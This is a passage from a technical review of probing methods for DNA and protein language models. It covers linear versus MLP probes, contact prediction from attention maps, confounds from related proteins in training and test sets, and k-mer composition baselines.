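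The untrained baseline that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg report doesn't help us judge these scores, because its 34 to 37% accuracy is worse than always answering "empty". The MLP that Li and colleagues trained on an untrained network is a better check. If "mine" and "yours" had been easy to read from that network, the MLP could probably have combined them with the turn to get the color, but it was wrong on a quarter of the squares.

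Li and colleagues correctly concluded that the trained model tracks the board, but they wrongly inferred from the gap between probes that the representation was nonlinear. The random-weight baseline could not have revealed this error. The MLP outperformed the linear probe by 1 to 3 points on the untrained network and by 11 to 21 points on the trained one, so the MLP was using something that training had produced. Training had produced two linear features, which Nanda suspects the MLP multiplied. Before the result was known, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing on top of linear features, while Wattenberg, a co-author of both Othello papers, had expected a truly nonlinear representation.

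A researcher who can redefine the labels freely can make almost any rule linear by moving the nonlinear step out of the probe and into the label. In this case, other evidence supported the new labels, including attention heads that attend only to one player's moves and edits along the probe's directions that changed the predicted moves. Without such evidence, the choice of label can be arbitrary. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg imagine a neuron that stores the squared distance between two objects. Its value is nonlinear in distance, but it may be the natural quantity for a model that computes gravity.

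### Eleven DNA models under two probes

On DNA models, switching from a linear probe to an MLP usually changes little. *GENEB* compared logistic regression with an MLP of 256 hidden units on 11 frozen models and 13 tasks, using the same vectors, data splits and random seeds. The MLP raised the average MCC by 0.011. Nearly half of the total gain came from HyenaDNA, whose average rose from 0.427 to 0.479. Excluding HyenaDNA, the mean gain would be 0.006.

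The ranking of the models was also stable, with a correlation of 0.973 between the two probes. *GENEB* reports that HyenaDNA's rank didn't change, but its scores show HyenaDNA overtaking GROVER (0.479 against 0.477). LucaOne also moves from third to second, and the smallest Nucleotide Transformer passes MutBERT. These three swaps between neighbors, among eleven models, account for the correlation of 0.973.

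Individual tasks varied much more:

| Task | Rank correlation between probes |
|---|---|
| Coding or non-coding DNA | 0.982 |
| Phage fragments | 0.982 |
| Long non-coding RNA in maize | 0.973 |
| Virus species | 0.945 |
| Histone mark H3K4me1 | 0.891 |
| Mouse enhancers | 0.891 |
| Human enhancers | 0.855 |
| Splice sites | 0.818 |
| Transcription factor binding | 0.809 |
| Open chromatin | 0.743 |
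| DNA methylation in *E. coli* | 0.673 |
| Promoters in one human cell line | 0.391 |
| Human regulatory regions | −0.082 |

*GENEB* attributes the negative value to the models having almost the same scores on that task, so their order is due to chance. The same may be true of the promoter task, where a correlation of 0.391 among only eleven models could easily be due to chance. The stable overall ranking is little help to a researcher who cares about one of these two tasks.

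The linear probe's regularization strength matters more than the choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe. When *GENEB* varied that strength over a ten-thousandfold range on the same models and tasks, the full-data rankings had an average correlation of only 0.766, and the two least similar rankings had a correlation of 0.436.

A small average gain also doesn't show that these models store everything linearly. A gain of 0.14 on one task and none on the other twelve would average 0.011. Omni-DNA's average fell by 0.009 with the MLP, even though an MLP of this size can express any rule that logistic regression can, so training sometimes missed a better solution. HyenaDNA's gain of 0.052 could come from nonlinear storage, interference between overlapping features, or the MLP learning more of the tasks from the labels than the linear probe did. Running both probes on an untrained HyenaDNA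 would help rule out the last explanation.

### The same trend from different probes

Comparing probe families can also show which findings depend on the probe. In *Match and Correct*, Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026) studied OpenFold, an open-source version of the structure predictor AlphaFold2. OpenFold's main trunk, the Evoformer, has 48 layers and keeps a vector for every pair of residues. The researchers trained three kinds of linear probe and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to predict the distance between two residues in OpenFold's final structure.

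For a linear probe shared by all proteins, R² rose from 0.50 at the start to 0.83 around layer 18, stayed almost level until layer 33 and then climbed to 0.93. XGBoost showed the same three phases at about the same layers. The plateau is therefore unlikely to come from distances moving into a form that XGBoost can read but a linear probe cannot.

A second finding depends more on the probe. Real distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined. In the decoded distances, violations of this rule rose and fell twice through the network. Between layers 20 and 30, they rose clearly with linear probes but only modestly with XGBoost, so part of that rise seems to reflect what linear probes can decode. Khire and colleagues caution that their trends depend on probe capacity.

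### A rule for reading the gap

Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Alignment Tax*, proposes a general rule for comparing a linear probe with an MLP. If the MLP does much better, the information is present in the representation but lies on a curved surface. If both perform at chance, the representation is uninformative.

Raju applied the rule to OpenFold and ProtMamba, a state-space protein model. The probes classified proteins as human or from the bacterium *E. coli*, with 200 sequences of each. Each sequence consisted of the first 50 residues of a real protein followed by random amino acids, for a total length of 100 to 800. The input to the probes was the average of the vectors for the 50 real residues. The table gives accuracy in percent, using the better of two MLPs.

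| Input length | OpenFold, linear | OpenFold, MLP | ProtMamba, linear | ProtMamba, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84.3 | 86.3 | 49.8 | 50.5 |
| 200 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| 400 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 800 | 77.3 | 75.0 | 49.8 | 50.0 |

For OpenFold, the MLP's lead grows to 5.3 points at length 400, but at 800 the MLP trails by 2.3 points. Chance is a simpler explanation than the one the rule implies, that the encoding of the same 50 residues becomes nonlinear and then linear again as the padding grows. With 400 sequences, a 5.3-point gap is just under two standard errors if the two probes' errors are independent. It is also the largest of four gaps, each calculated with the better of two MLPs. Raju also finds no significant difference between the two probes' rates of decline, and describes OpenFold's encoding as linear.

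Even a large, reliable gap would not show that the model's representation is curved. Both axes of the XOR square are straight, and so were the features in the Othello model, where the MLP led by more than 20 points. In Raju's task, an MLP might combine the frequencies of several amino acids into a rule for telling the species apart, even if the model had computed no such rule. Training both probes on amino acid counts and on an untrained OpenFold would test this, but Raju reports neither baseline for these probes. If the MLP's lead were as large on the counts, it would more likely come from the probe than from the model. If the lead appeared only on the trained model, the Othello case suggests looking next for simpler features that the MLP might be combining.

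The other half of the rule, that a representation is uninformative if both the linear and nonlinear probes fail, is no more reliable. Another layer or readout might succeed, as with DNABERT-2's splice sites, and Raju tested only averaged vectors from one layer, with a few hundred labels.

ProtMamba may also not have been working properly in this test. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would make a prediction equally hard, so guessing uniformly among the 20 standard amino acids would score 20. ProtMamba scored 40.1 in Raju's test, which Raju calls reasonable but is worse than uniform guessing. An input in the wrong format or a fault in loading the model could cause both the high perplexity and the failed probes. Until someone rules that out, the probe scores are weak evidence about what ProtMamba learned, and they don't support the claim in Raju's comparison of architectures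 that state-space models are empty. Feng and colleagues got some of their best DNA results from the averaged vectors of Caduceus, another state-space model.

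## What have probes shown about protein language models?

In one of the earliest results on these models, Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020) used a logistic regression to predict which residues of a protein are in contact (*Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*). The regression had only 661 weights, which makes this one of the hardest results to attribute to the probe rather than the model. They tested several models, and the best was ESM-1b, a masked-token model with 650 million weights.

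### Contacts from 661 weights

The probe reads attention maps instead of vectors. For every pair of residues, each of ESM-1b's 660 attention heads computes a number that determines how much one residue draws on the other. Rao and colleagues made each map symmetric, then subtracted what they would expect from residues that attract attention from everywhere:

corrected a(i, j) = a(i, j) − (sum of row i × sum of column j) / (sum of the whole map)

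The logistic regression turns a pair's 660 corrected numbers into a contact probability. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushed most of them to zero, leaving 102 heads. Rao and colleagues trained the probe on 20 proteins and tested it on 14,842. For a protein of L residues, they considered only pairs at least 24 positions apart, took the L most likely contacts, and measured what share were real.

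The probe was compared with Gremlin, a standard method that fits a separate statistical model to each protein's relatives. Gremlin detects coevolution. Residues in contact tend to change together over evolutionary time, because a change in one is often harmful unless a change in the other compensates for it.

| Method | Correct long-range contacts (%) |
|---|---|
| Gremlin, using ESM-1b's pretraining sequences | 31.3 |
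| Gremlin, using a larger collection | 39.3 |
| ESM-1b, best single head | 29.3 |
| ESM-1b, probe trained on 1 protein | 39.2 |
| ESM-1b, probe trained on 20 proteins | 41.1 |
| ESM-1b, probe trained on Gremlin's predictions for 20 proteins | 39.9 |
| ESM-1 with 6 layers, probe trained on 20 proteins | 13.2 |

The probe had little room to learn the task itself. A single protein of 200 residues has about 19,000 pairs at least six positions apart, while 661 weights can memorize only about 1,300 random labels by Cover's formula. The probe also takes one pair at a time as input and applies the same weights to every pair, so it can't store the contacts of particular proteins. The same kind of probe did badly on a weaker model, and precision rose steadily during pretraining as the models got better at predicting hidden residues. Results from one training protein, however, depend on which protein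 is used. Over 100 repetitions, the standard deviation was 8.9 points with one protein and 0.3 with 20.

More supervision added little. On a separate set of 15 hard targets, a bilinear probe trained on about 700 times as many structures as the logistic regression reached 20.1%, compared with the regression's 18.6%.

### What does "encodes structure" mean?

Contacts could be accessible even if the model has learned nothing about why proteins fold. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) considers three explanations for ESM-2's success. The model might have learned the physics of folding, it might store a table of coevolving positions for each protein family, or it might store statistics about pairs of short sequence motifs, which different families can share.

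One test of the first explanation used 18 protein isoforms, which are variants of a protein made by splicing the same gene's RNA differently. In each of them, splicing removes part of a folded region. For example, one isoform of human myoglobin lacks two helices. ESMFold, which predicts structures from ESM-2's vectors, placed the remaining residues almost exactly where they sit in the complete protein, with a typical deviation of 0.81 angstroms (an atom is a few angstroms across). This exposed water-repelling residues that the missing helices would have covered, which makes the predicted shape implausible. AlphaFold2 made the same apparent mistake. The evidence against learned physics is strong but indirect, because nobody has measured the real structures of these isoforms.

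Zhang and colleagues hid an entire protein from ESM-2 except for two segments of 11 residues each that touch in the folded protein, and gradually revealed the residues next to them. For segments more than 100 residues apart, half the pairs regained their predicted contacts once about 30 neighboring residues were visible on each outer side. Revealing neighbors worked about 2.5 times as well as revealing residues at random. The predicted contacts often returned abruptly. In the starch-binding protein SusD, the predicted contact between two helices was absent with 13 neighbors visible on each side and fully present with 14.

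This favors motif pairs over whole-family tables, although Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a visible stretch might also help the model recognize the whole protein. A rough parameter count also supports motif pairs. Storing every pairwise dependency for about 20,000 families would take 261 billion parameters, far more than ESM-2 has. Storing only about four interactions per position would take 4 billion, close to the size at which ESM-2 models stop improving much.

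Their other method needs no contact labels. They change each residue to each of the 20 amino acids and record how ESM-2's predictions change at every other position. Strong dependencies between positions identified long-range contacts with 80% precision, compared with 67% for a linear coevolution model and 87% for ESM-2's supervised contact probe. (These figures count only the L/2 likeliest pairs and come from proteins with more than 1,000 known relatives, so they aren't comparable with the 2020 scores.)

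The contact probe's success is therefore real, but "ESM-2 encodes structure" is ambiguous. In natural proteins, the positions that coevolve are largely those that touch, so the success of a probe trained on known structures doesn't show which of the two properties the model represents. Rao and colleagues found that a probe trained on Gremlin's coevolution signals did almost as well as one trained on real contacts. A safer claim is that the model stores statistics about which motifs occur together, and that a small linear probe can read contacts from them.

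### What 370 experiments found

Predicting which residues are in contact is close to what a protein model learns from filling in hidden residues. In *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, Li, Amini and colleagues (2024) tested whether pretraining also improves predictions of other properties, and whether more pretraining keeps improving them. Their 370 experiments varied the task, architecture, model size, layer and amount of pretraining. They used transformers from the ESM family and convolutional networks called CARP, with up to 670 million weights.

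For most tasks, they averaged the residue vectors from each layer and fitted a linear probe. For secondary structure, they used each residue's vector separately. They compared the results with three baselines:

- a linear probe on a one-hot encoding, which represents each amino acid by a 1 in its own coordinate and zeros elsewhere
- the same architecture with random weights
- the same architecture with its pretrained weights randomly shuffled, which preserves their overall distribution but destroys what the network computes

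The tasks included predicting a protein's melting temperature and its location in the cell. Others used variants of a single protein, either GB1 (a small antibody-binding domain) or the shell protein of the virus AAV. Some of these used variants with few mutations for training and variants with more for testing. The table gives results from the last layer of the largest CARP model. Secondary structure and location scores are accuracies, and the others are rank correlations with measured values.

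| Task | One-hot | Random weights | Shuffled weights | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary structure (CB513 test set) | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Location in the cell | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Melting temperature | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| AAV, from at most two mutations to more | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| GB1, from poor variants to good ones | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
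| GB1, random split | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| AAV, from one mutation to more | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| GB1, from at most two mutations to more | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

Li and colleagues sort the tasks into three groups. Secondary structure prediction improved with pretraining, and improved further with larger models, deeper layers and longer pretraining. The next five tasks in the table also improved with pretraining, but most of the improvement came in the first three to five layers, and better pretraining did not reliably add more. They conclude that pretraining did not help with the last two.

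The third group is less clear than this suggests. By the study's test, the largest CARP model beat both random and shuffled weights on the two tasks, with p-values of about 0.04 or lower, but the largest ESM model did not beat random weights on either. The GB1 task has only 381 training sequences, fewer than the 1,280 coordinates in each vector, so a linear probe can fit the training data perfectly and its results depend heavily on regularization.

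The apparent gain from pretraining also depends on the baseline. On the random GB1 split, the pretrained model scored 8 points above the one-hot baseline but only 4 above the model with random weights. For secondary structure, the one-hot baseline presumably uses only one residue at a time. The model with random weights scores slightly higher, probably because it mixes in information from neighboring residues, and pretraining still improves on that score by a large margin.

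Li and colleagues counted a task as continuing to gain only if its score had a rank correlation above 0.9 with both layer number and pretraining performance. They call these thresholds arbitrary. The correlation with pretraining performance also combines the effects of model size and longer pretraining. Their p-values imply that it covers 12 saved versions of CARP, four from each of three model sizes, and every version of a larger model had a better pretraining loss than any version of a smaller one. If size always helped but longer pretraining made no difference, the expected correlation would still be about 0.895. On CB513, however, the correlation was 1.00, which is possible only if longer pretraining helped at every size.

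A bigger model can also score better for reasons unrelated to pretraining. Li and colleagues report that untrained ESM models improved with size on two tasks, in similar proportion to the pretrained ones. Their table doesn't show proportionally similar gains for predicting location in the cell, where the untrained score rose from 0.34 to 0.35 and the pretrained score from 0.56 to 0.62.

A larger probe used attention pooling followed by a small MLP. On the largest CARP model, the linear probe did better than this one on six of the seven tasks with pooled vectors. When trained on poor GB1 variants and tested on good ones, the linear probe scored 0.48 and the larger probe 0.15. Fine-tuned models often scored higher than either probe, so the linear scores leveled off even though higher scores were possible.

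### Later results on size, pooling and layers

*Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* (Vieira, Handojo and Wilke, 2025) tested models with 8 million to 15 billion weights. The probe was Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. It predicted 12 properties of a diverse set of proteins and the effects of mutations in about 40 experimental datasets.

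Larger models helped only moderately. ESM-2 with 150 million weights slightly outperformed the 3-billion-weight version on mutation effects, and every tested model in the newer ESM C family, the smallest with 300 million weights, outperformed the 15-billion-weight ESM-2. The probe may be part of the reason, because larger ESM-2 models have longer vectors. The vectors have 320 coordinates at 8 million weights and 5,120 at 15 billion, so a linear probe on the largest model has 16 times as many weights to fit as one on the smallest. Consistent with this, the largest model began to outperform the others when there was enough data for Lasso to use more of its coordinates. A ranking by model size at one dataset size therefore partly reflects how many labels the probe had.

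Vieira and colleagues also found that averaging the residue vectors, or mean pooling, beat every other way of compressing them. On mutation data, its average advantage was 5 to 20 percentage points of explained variance, although some alternatives did better on individual datasets. On diverse proteins, the advantage was 20 to 80 points, partly because the predicted properties included amino acid frequencies and the share of residues in each kind of secondary structure. These properties are themselves averages over residues, which favors mean pooling.

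Vieira and colleagues' results on layers disagree with earlier ones. The 2022 abstract of *Pretrained protein language model transfer learning* reported that middle layers can work as well as later ones, and Li and colleagues found the same for many tasks. When Vieira and colleagues probed all 30 layers of the smallest ESM C model on 40 mutation datasets, the last layer was most often the best, and when it wasn't, the second-to-last usually was. Joeres and colleagues, who included two ESM C models among their 13, usually found an earlier layer best. The difference could come from the model, the tasks or the Lasso penalty, but nobody has yet varied them one at a time.

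Bikias, Stamkopoulos and Reddy (2025) ran more than 3,150 experiments with frozen and fine-tuned models in *PLMFit*. For AAV and GB1 variants resembling the training data, predictions using the first quarter of the layers were about as good as those using all of them. Predictions of secondary structure and melting temperature improved with depth. The melting temperature result contradicts Li and colleagues, who used the same data source and found no improvement in deeper layers of frozen models. The results may differ because *PLMFit* describes a trend across both frozen and fine-tuned models.

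A linear head appears in the best configuration for all eight of *PLMFit*'s tasks, but seven of those configurations used fine-tuning, so this is weak evidence that frozen vectors store the answers linearly. Frozen models sometimes did poorly. For AAV variants, with training data limited to single mutations, they had an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.565 for a baseline trained on the one-hot sequence and an average of 0.75 for fine-tuned models. Since the frozen vectors are computed from the sequence, their lower score than the baseline's probably means that pooling had removed the relevant details or left them hard to extract.

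Choosing a layer separately for each protein can also help. In *Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language*, Hart, Han and colleagues (2026) attached an MLP with one hidden layer to every layer of three models and stopped at the first confident prediction. This improved scores on tasks other than structure by 0.4 to 7.0 percentage points. If no prediction was confident enough, one version used the most confident prediction from any layer.

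### Relatives in the training set

Related proteins often share functions as well as sequences and shapes. In most of these comparisons, a probe can therefore identify a test protein's family from its vector and assign it the label of a relative in the training set, even if the vector holds no more direct information about the property. This problem is rarely as severe for text probes.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 families of ten proteins each, and every member of a family has the same label. A researcher puts each protein in the training set with 80% probability. The chance that a test protein has none of its nine relatives in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. A probe that memorizes one label per family would therefore get almost every test protein right.

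The usual remedy is to split by sequence identity. Researchers align the sequences and group proteins whose percentage of matching residues exceeds a threshold. They then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. Thresholds vary greatly. Hart and colleagues used data with up to 95% similarity between training and test proteins for enzyme function and biological process, but at most 30% for location in the cell and 25% for secondary structure. At 95%, a test protein of 300 residues can differ from a training protein at as few as 15 positions. Scores from such different splits are weak evidence of which property a model represents best.

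Even a strict threshold doesn't fully remove the problem, because distant relatives can keep the same fold with less than 25% sequence identity. A protein model may learn to group such relatives together. The probe's success would then show that the vectors reflect ancestry, not that they represent, say, heat resistance.

Memorizing protein families helps a probe more on some tasks than on others. Secondary structure changes from residue to residue, and Li and colleagues' 8,678 training proteins probably contain more than a million residues. A linear probe with 3,843 weights can't memorize a separate pattern for each family. Memorization is even less of a concern for the contact probe, which worked after training on a single protein. GB1 variants all belong to one family, so recognizing the family doesn't help a probe distinguish them. The confound is worst for labels that apply to whole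 proteins from many families, such as location, enzyme function and melting temperature. If 9,500 proteins fall into 2,000 families, and the vectors within each family lie close together, a probe has only about 2,000 labels to memorize. By Cover's count, a linear probe on 1,280 coordinates can do that for two classes.

Splitting the probe's data also does not change the pretraining data. Rao and colleagues found that ESM-1b predicts contacts somewhat better for proteins with more relatives in its pretraining set. A probe should reveal what the model remembers from pretraining, but a high score on well-studied families is limited evidence about unusual proteins.

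### An untrained protein model still recognizes relatives

A baseline with random weights can show how well a probe performs using sequence similarity alone. In *Diffusion Sequence Models for Enhanced Protein Representation and Generation*, Hallee, Rafailidis and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of ESM-2 with a method that hides varying shares of each sequence. They compared the resulting model's averaged vectors with two controls, random vectors and the vectors from a 35-million-weight ESM-2 with random weights.

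The random vectors hold no information about the protein, but the random network's outputs do, because the network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. If two proteins match at 95% of their positions, the network performs nearly the same arbitrary calculation on both, so their averaged vectors end up close together. Hallee and colleagues therefore use the network's score as a benchmark for what basic sequence similarity can achieve.

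Their main comparison doesn't subtract this benchmark. It rescales each model's score p as

(p − r) / (q − r)

where r is the score with random vectors and q is the best model's score. Every pretrained model thus gets credit for similarity that an untrained network would also preserve.

Hallee and colleagues call their probe linear, but it is a network with three hidden layers, two of them with 8,192 units. With input vectors of 1,280 numbers and ten output classes, it has about 80 million weights. One of their ten-class tasks has 8,700 training proteins, so the probe has more than 9,000 weights per protein. A probe this large could easily learn a label for every protein family it can recognize.

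In Li and colleagues' study, linear probes on untrained ESM models reached rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.38 on melting temperature, compared with 0.12 for the one-hot encoding. Li and colleagues attribute such scores to the architecture and its large number of parameters, while Hallee and colleagues would suspect that the probe relies on similarities between related proteins. Splitting the data by family could help decide between these explanations. If the untrained network's score fell to chance on new families, the probe had probably been relying on those similarities. If the score stayed about as high, a more general cue, such as the overall mix of amino acids, would be more likely.

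### A control task for families

An adaptation of Hewitt and Liang's control task could measure family recall directly. There seems to be no published version, so the one below is hypothetical and its numbers are invented.

A researcher groups the proteins into families and gives all members of each family the same random label, drawn using the real label frequencies. They then train the same probe on the real labels and on the random labels, once with each family's members spread across the training and test sets and once with whole families held out.

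| Split | Real labels | Random family labels |
|---|---|---|
| Members of each family on both sides | 80% | 75% |
| Whole families held out | 55% | 40% |

In the first row, the probe recalls random family labels almost as well as it predicts real ones, so recall could account for most of the 80%. In the second row, the probe can't have learned the random labels of new families, so the best possible control score under Pimentel and colleagues' formula is the share of the most common label, here 40%. The real score of 55% is 15 points higher, which is better evidence than the first row that the vectors contain information about the property that carries over between families.

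A control task for secondary structure would need to assign a random label to each position in a protein family's alignment, so that corresponding residues in related proteins share a label. One label per family would be too easy to memorize.

As in *Probing via Prompting*, the control score would depend on the vectors as well as the probe. Pretraining may make protein families easier to recognize, which would raise the control score and lower selectivity even though the model had learned something useful. Also running the control on an untrained ESM-2 would show how much of the family recognition comes from pretraining and how much from similarity between the sequences.

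## Do probes on DNA models read more than sequence composition?

A probe on a protein model can score well by recognizing related proteins. A probe on a DNA model can use a simpler shortcut, composition, which is how often each short string of letters occurs in a sequence. These strings can be counted without a model, so a probe's score is evidence about pretraining only to the extent that it exceeds the score obtained from the counts alone.

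### Counting short strings

A k-mer baseline is a classifier whose only input is the frequency of each k-mer, or run of k letters, in a sequence. Sliding a two-letter window along ACGACTAC one letter at a time gives the 2-mers AC, CG, GA, AC, CT, TA and AC. AC has a frequency of 3/7, the other four strings have 1/7 each, and the remaining 11 of the 16 possible 2-mers have zero. With k = 6 there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible strings, but a sequence of 300 letters has only 295 windows, so more than 90% of its 6-mer frequencies are zero.

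Many genomic labels correlate with sequence composition. Transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, bind to short motifs, and a 6-mer can cover much of one. Patel, Singhal and colleagues (2024) point out in *DART-Eval* that regulatory DNA also tends to contain more G and C than the rest of the genome. A classifier can therefore separate enhancers from random stretches of the genome without detecting any motifs, unless the researcher chooses negative examples with matching composition. Several commonly used datasets match negative examples only in length.

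Counts of k-letter strings discard each string's position and any arrangement that spans more than k letters. They should do badly on splice sites, where the task is to identify which of many GT pairs the cell uses.

### Five frozen models against 4,096 counts

In *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, Civale, Bagdanov and Magi compared 6-mer frequencies with five frozen models on the 57 datasets that Feng and colleagues collected. They averaged each model's final-layer vectors and trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They also tried a linear probe and an MLP with two hidden layers.

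The table shows how often the 6-mer forest won, then, for each probe, the average MCC of each model's vectors minus that of the 6-mers. The last column gives the change when a forest receives the vectors as well as the 6-mers.

| Model | Datasets won by 6-mers | Forest | Linear | MLP | Vectors added to 6-mers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTv3 (650 million weights) | 13 | +0.061 | +0.096 | +0.069 | +0.072 |
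| Caduceus | 26 | −0.006 | +0.012 | +0.003 | +0.022 |
| HyenaDNA | 40 | −0.052 | −0.009 | −0.016 | −0.016 |
| DNABERT-2 | 44 | −0.088 | −0.078 | −0.089 | −0.034 |
| Evo 2 (1 billion weights) | 52 | −0.222 | −0.260 | −0.260 | −0.075 |

NTv3, the third generation of Nucleotide Transformer, is the only model with a clear lead over the 6-mer counts. With a forest probe, it averaged an MCC of 0.562, compared with 0.500 for the counts. The lead is largest with the linear probe, so it doesn't depend on forests handling thousands of mostly zero counts poorly. The models rank in the same order under all three probes.

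These results cover only the final layer, which is often a poor one to probe, and this may partly explain Evo 2's very low scores. In the scores for individual datasets, HyenaDNA beats the best k-mer counts on 33 datasets, but the summary statistics give 8. The HyenaDNA and Caduceus columns appear to be swapped in the individual scores, so the summary statistics are safer to use for those two models.

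### How extra features can lower a score

The test that adds a model's vectors to the 6-mer counts follows the same idea as conditional probing. It measures what the model contributes beyond those counts. Adding NTv3's vectors improved the score on 46 of the 57 datasets, and adding Evo 2's improved it on only 8.

Adding features can lower a classifier's accuracy even though it removes no information. The best possible classifier can ignore the added features, but a real one has to learn a good rule from a limited number of labels. At each split, the trees in these forests consider only a random subset of the features, whose size is the square root of the total. With 4,096 counts alone, the subset contains 64 counts. Adding Evo 2's 1,920 coordinates brings the total to 6,016 features and the subset to 77, of which only about 52 are counts.

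The new coordinates can also lead a tree to fit chance patterns. If a 6-mer occurs at most once in any sequence, a tree can use its count to split the training examples in only one way. If a coordinate has a different value for every sequence, the tree can split the examples between any two neighboring values, and one of those splits may match the labels by chance. Evo 2's vectors may therefore contain information beyond composition even though this forest did better without them (−0.075). NTv3's vectors, with 1,536 coordinates, dilute the counts almost as much and still helped.

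A gain is also ambiguous, because a classifier can do better when it receives the same information in a more convenient form. The 6-mer frequencies determine the 4-mer and 5-mer frequencies, except for small effects at the ends of a sequence. Yet when Civale and colleagues gave the classifier all three, the number of datasets on which the counts beat NTv3 rose from 13 to 19, and the number on which they beat DNABERT-2 rose from 44 to 53. Even the 256 4-mer frequencies alone beat NTv3 on 16 datasets. Some of NTv3's +0.072 could have the same cause, since its vectors may summarize the counts in a form that is easier for a forest to use. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because NTv3 still beat the combined counts on most datasets.

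Counting each 6-mer and its reverse complement as one feature could also strengthen the baseline. DNA has two complementary strands, so a protein binding site with the sequence AACG on one strand has the sequence CGTT on the other. Merging these pairs cuts the number of features from 4,096 to 2,080, and it raised the score on 20 of the 26 datasets where the choice of strand should not matter.

### Had NTv3 already seen the labels?

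The meaning of NTv3's lead depends on whether its developers trained it on experimental labels. *A foundational model for joint sequence-function multi-species modeling at scale* (Boshar, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model fills in hidden letters in genomes from more than 128,000 species. In post-training, it also learns to predict about 16,000 experimental measurements along the genome, together with annotations that mark promoters, enhancers and splice sites. Many of the 57 datasets test for the same properties, so a probe on the post-trained model could partly be recovering labels the model learned in post-training.

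Civale and colleagues seem to have used the version of NTv3 without post-training. They call the model "NTv3-650M", but their list of licenses links to a checkpoint named NTv3_650M_pre, which is listed as pretrained only on InstaDeep's *NTv3* page. Some doubt remains because they also mention six-letter tokens and 24 species when describing the model. NTv3 uses single-letter tokens, and the 24 species come from its post-training.

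If the link is right, NTv3's lead comes from raw sequence and the model's architecture. Annotation still had some influence, because Boshar and colleagues sampled regions around genes more heavily during pretraining. The heavier sampling could help with splice sites and promoters, where NTv3's gains over the counts were among the largest.

Civale and colleagues didn't test an untrained NTv3. The model has convolutional layers, which combine neighboring letters even when their weights are random, so an untrained copy might outperform the counts on some tasks. Boshar and colleagues found that starting from pretrained weights consistently worked better than starting from random ones. But they fine-tuned both versions, so the result doesn't show what the frozen vectors contained.

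### Shuffling a sequence without changing its counts

Some changes to a sequence preserve its k-mer counts. For example, ACGACTAC and ACTACGAC contain the same six 3-mers: ACG, CGA, GAC, ACT, CTA and TAC. AC occurs three times in each, and swapping the G and T between its copies changes the order of the 3-mers but not their counts. To preserve 6-mer counts, a program swaps the segments between copies of a repeated five-letter string.

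Such a shuffle doesn't change a k-mer baseline's score, so if a probe's score falls, the probe was using something other than k-mer composition. Civale and colleagues tested linear probes on three of the models, using three shuffled versions of each dataset. The table gives the average drop in MCC.

| Model | Probe trained on original sequences | Probe retrained on shuffled sequences |
|---|---|---|
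| NTv3 | 0.143 | 0.079 |
| HyenaDNA | 0.063 | 0.030 |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.024 | 0.013 |

Retraining the probe on shuffled sequences is the fairer test. A probe trained on natural sequences may fail on shuffled ones just because their vectors differ from those it was trained on, whereas a retrained probe can use whatever information survives the shuffling. NTv3 still lost accuracy on 53 of the 57 datasets after retraining. The average drop was 0.079, about 80% of NTv3's 0.096 lead over 6-mers under a linear probe. The two experiments used somewhat different settings, but together they suggest that sequence order accounts for much of NTv3's advantage.

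The shuffle doesn't show what kind of order matters, because it changes the counts of longer strings. In the example, TACG replaces the 4-mer GACT. A probe that relied on a ten-letter motif would therefore lose accuracy even if it didn't use the arrangement of motifs across the sequence.

The average drop may also be too small, because many short sequences have no valid shuffle. Eight of the datasets, which cover chemical modifications of DNA, use 41-letter sequences. Each sequence has 37 five-letter windows, which form 666 pairs. In random DNA, two windows match with a probability of 1/1,024, so the average sequence has fewer than one matching pair. A sequence can be shuffled only if one five-letter string occurs three times or two repeated strings have copies that alternate, so most of these sequences probably stayed the same.

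HyenaDNA's probe score fell by 0.030 after shuffling, so the model's vectors reflect sequence order in a way that matters for the labels. However, adding those vectors to the 6-mers lowered the average score.

### How much of an averaged vector is composition?

Mean pooling itself pushes a representation toward composition. Suppose that each token's vector depended only on the six letters around it, so that hᵢ = f(wᵢ), where wᵢ is the 6-mer at position i. The average over T positions would be

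e = (1/T) · Σ f(wᵢ) = Σ frequency(w) · f(w)

where the second sum runs over all 4,096 possible 6-mers. However complicated the function f is, the average is a weighted sum of the 6-mer frequencies. It can contain more only if the token vectors reflect a wider context.

Civale and colleagues measured how closely the real models follow this pattern. They used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict every coordinate of the averaged vector from the 6-mer frequencies. This splits the vector into a predicted part and a remainder:

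e = predicted part + remainder

They then calculated the share of variance predicted on new sequences, averaged over coordinates. The median across datasets was highest for HyenaDNA (0.75) and Caduceus (0.71), lower for NTv3 (0.51), and lowest for DNABERT-2 (0.19) and Evo 2 (0.17). DNABERT-2 and Evo 2 also had the lowest scores, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned a lot beyond composition. For these two and HyenaDNA, a classifier did about as well with the predicted part as with the full vector, or better, so what the regression couldn't predict was of little use on these tasks. For NTv3, the full vector scored higher than the predicted part, by 0.047 with a forest and 0.086 with a linear probe.

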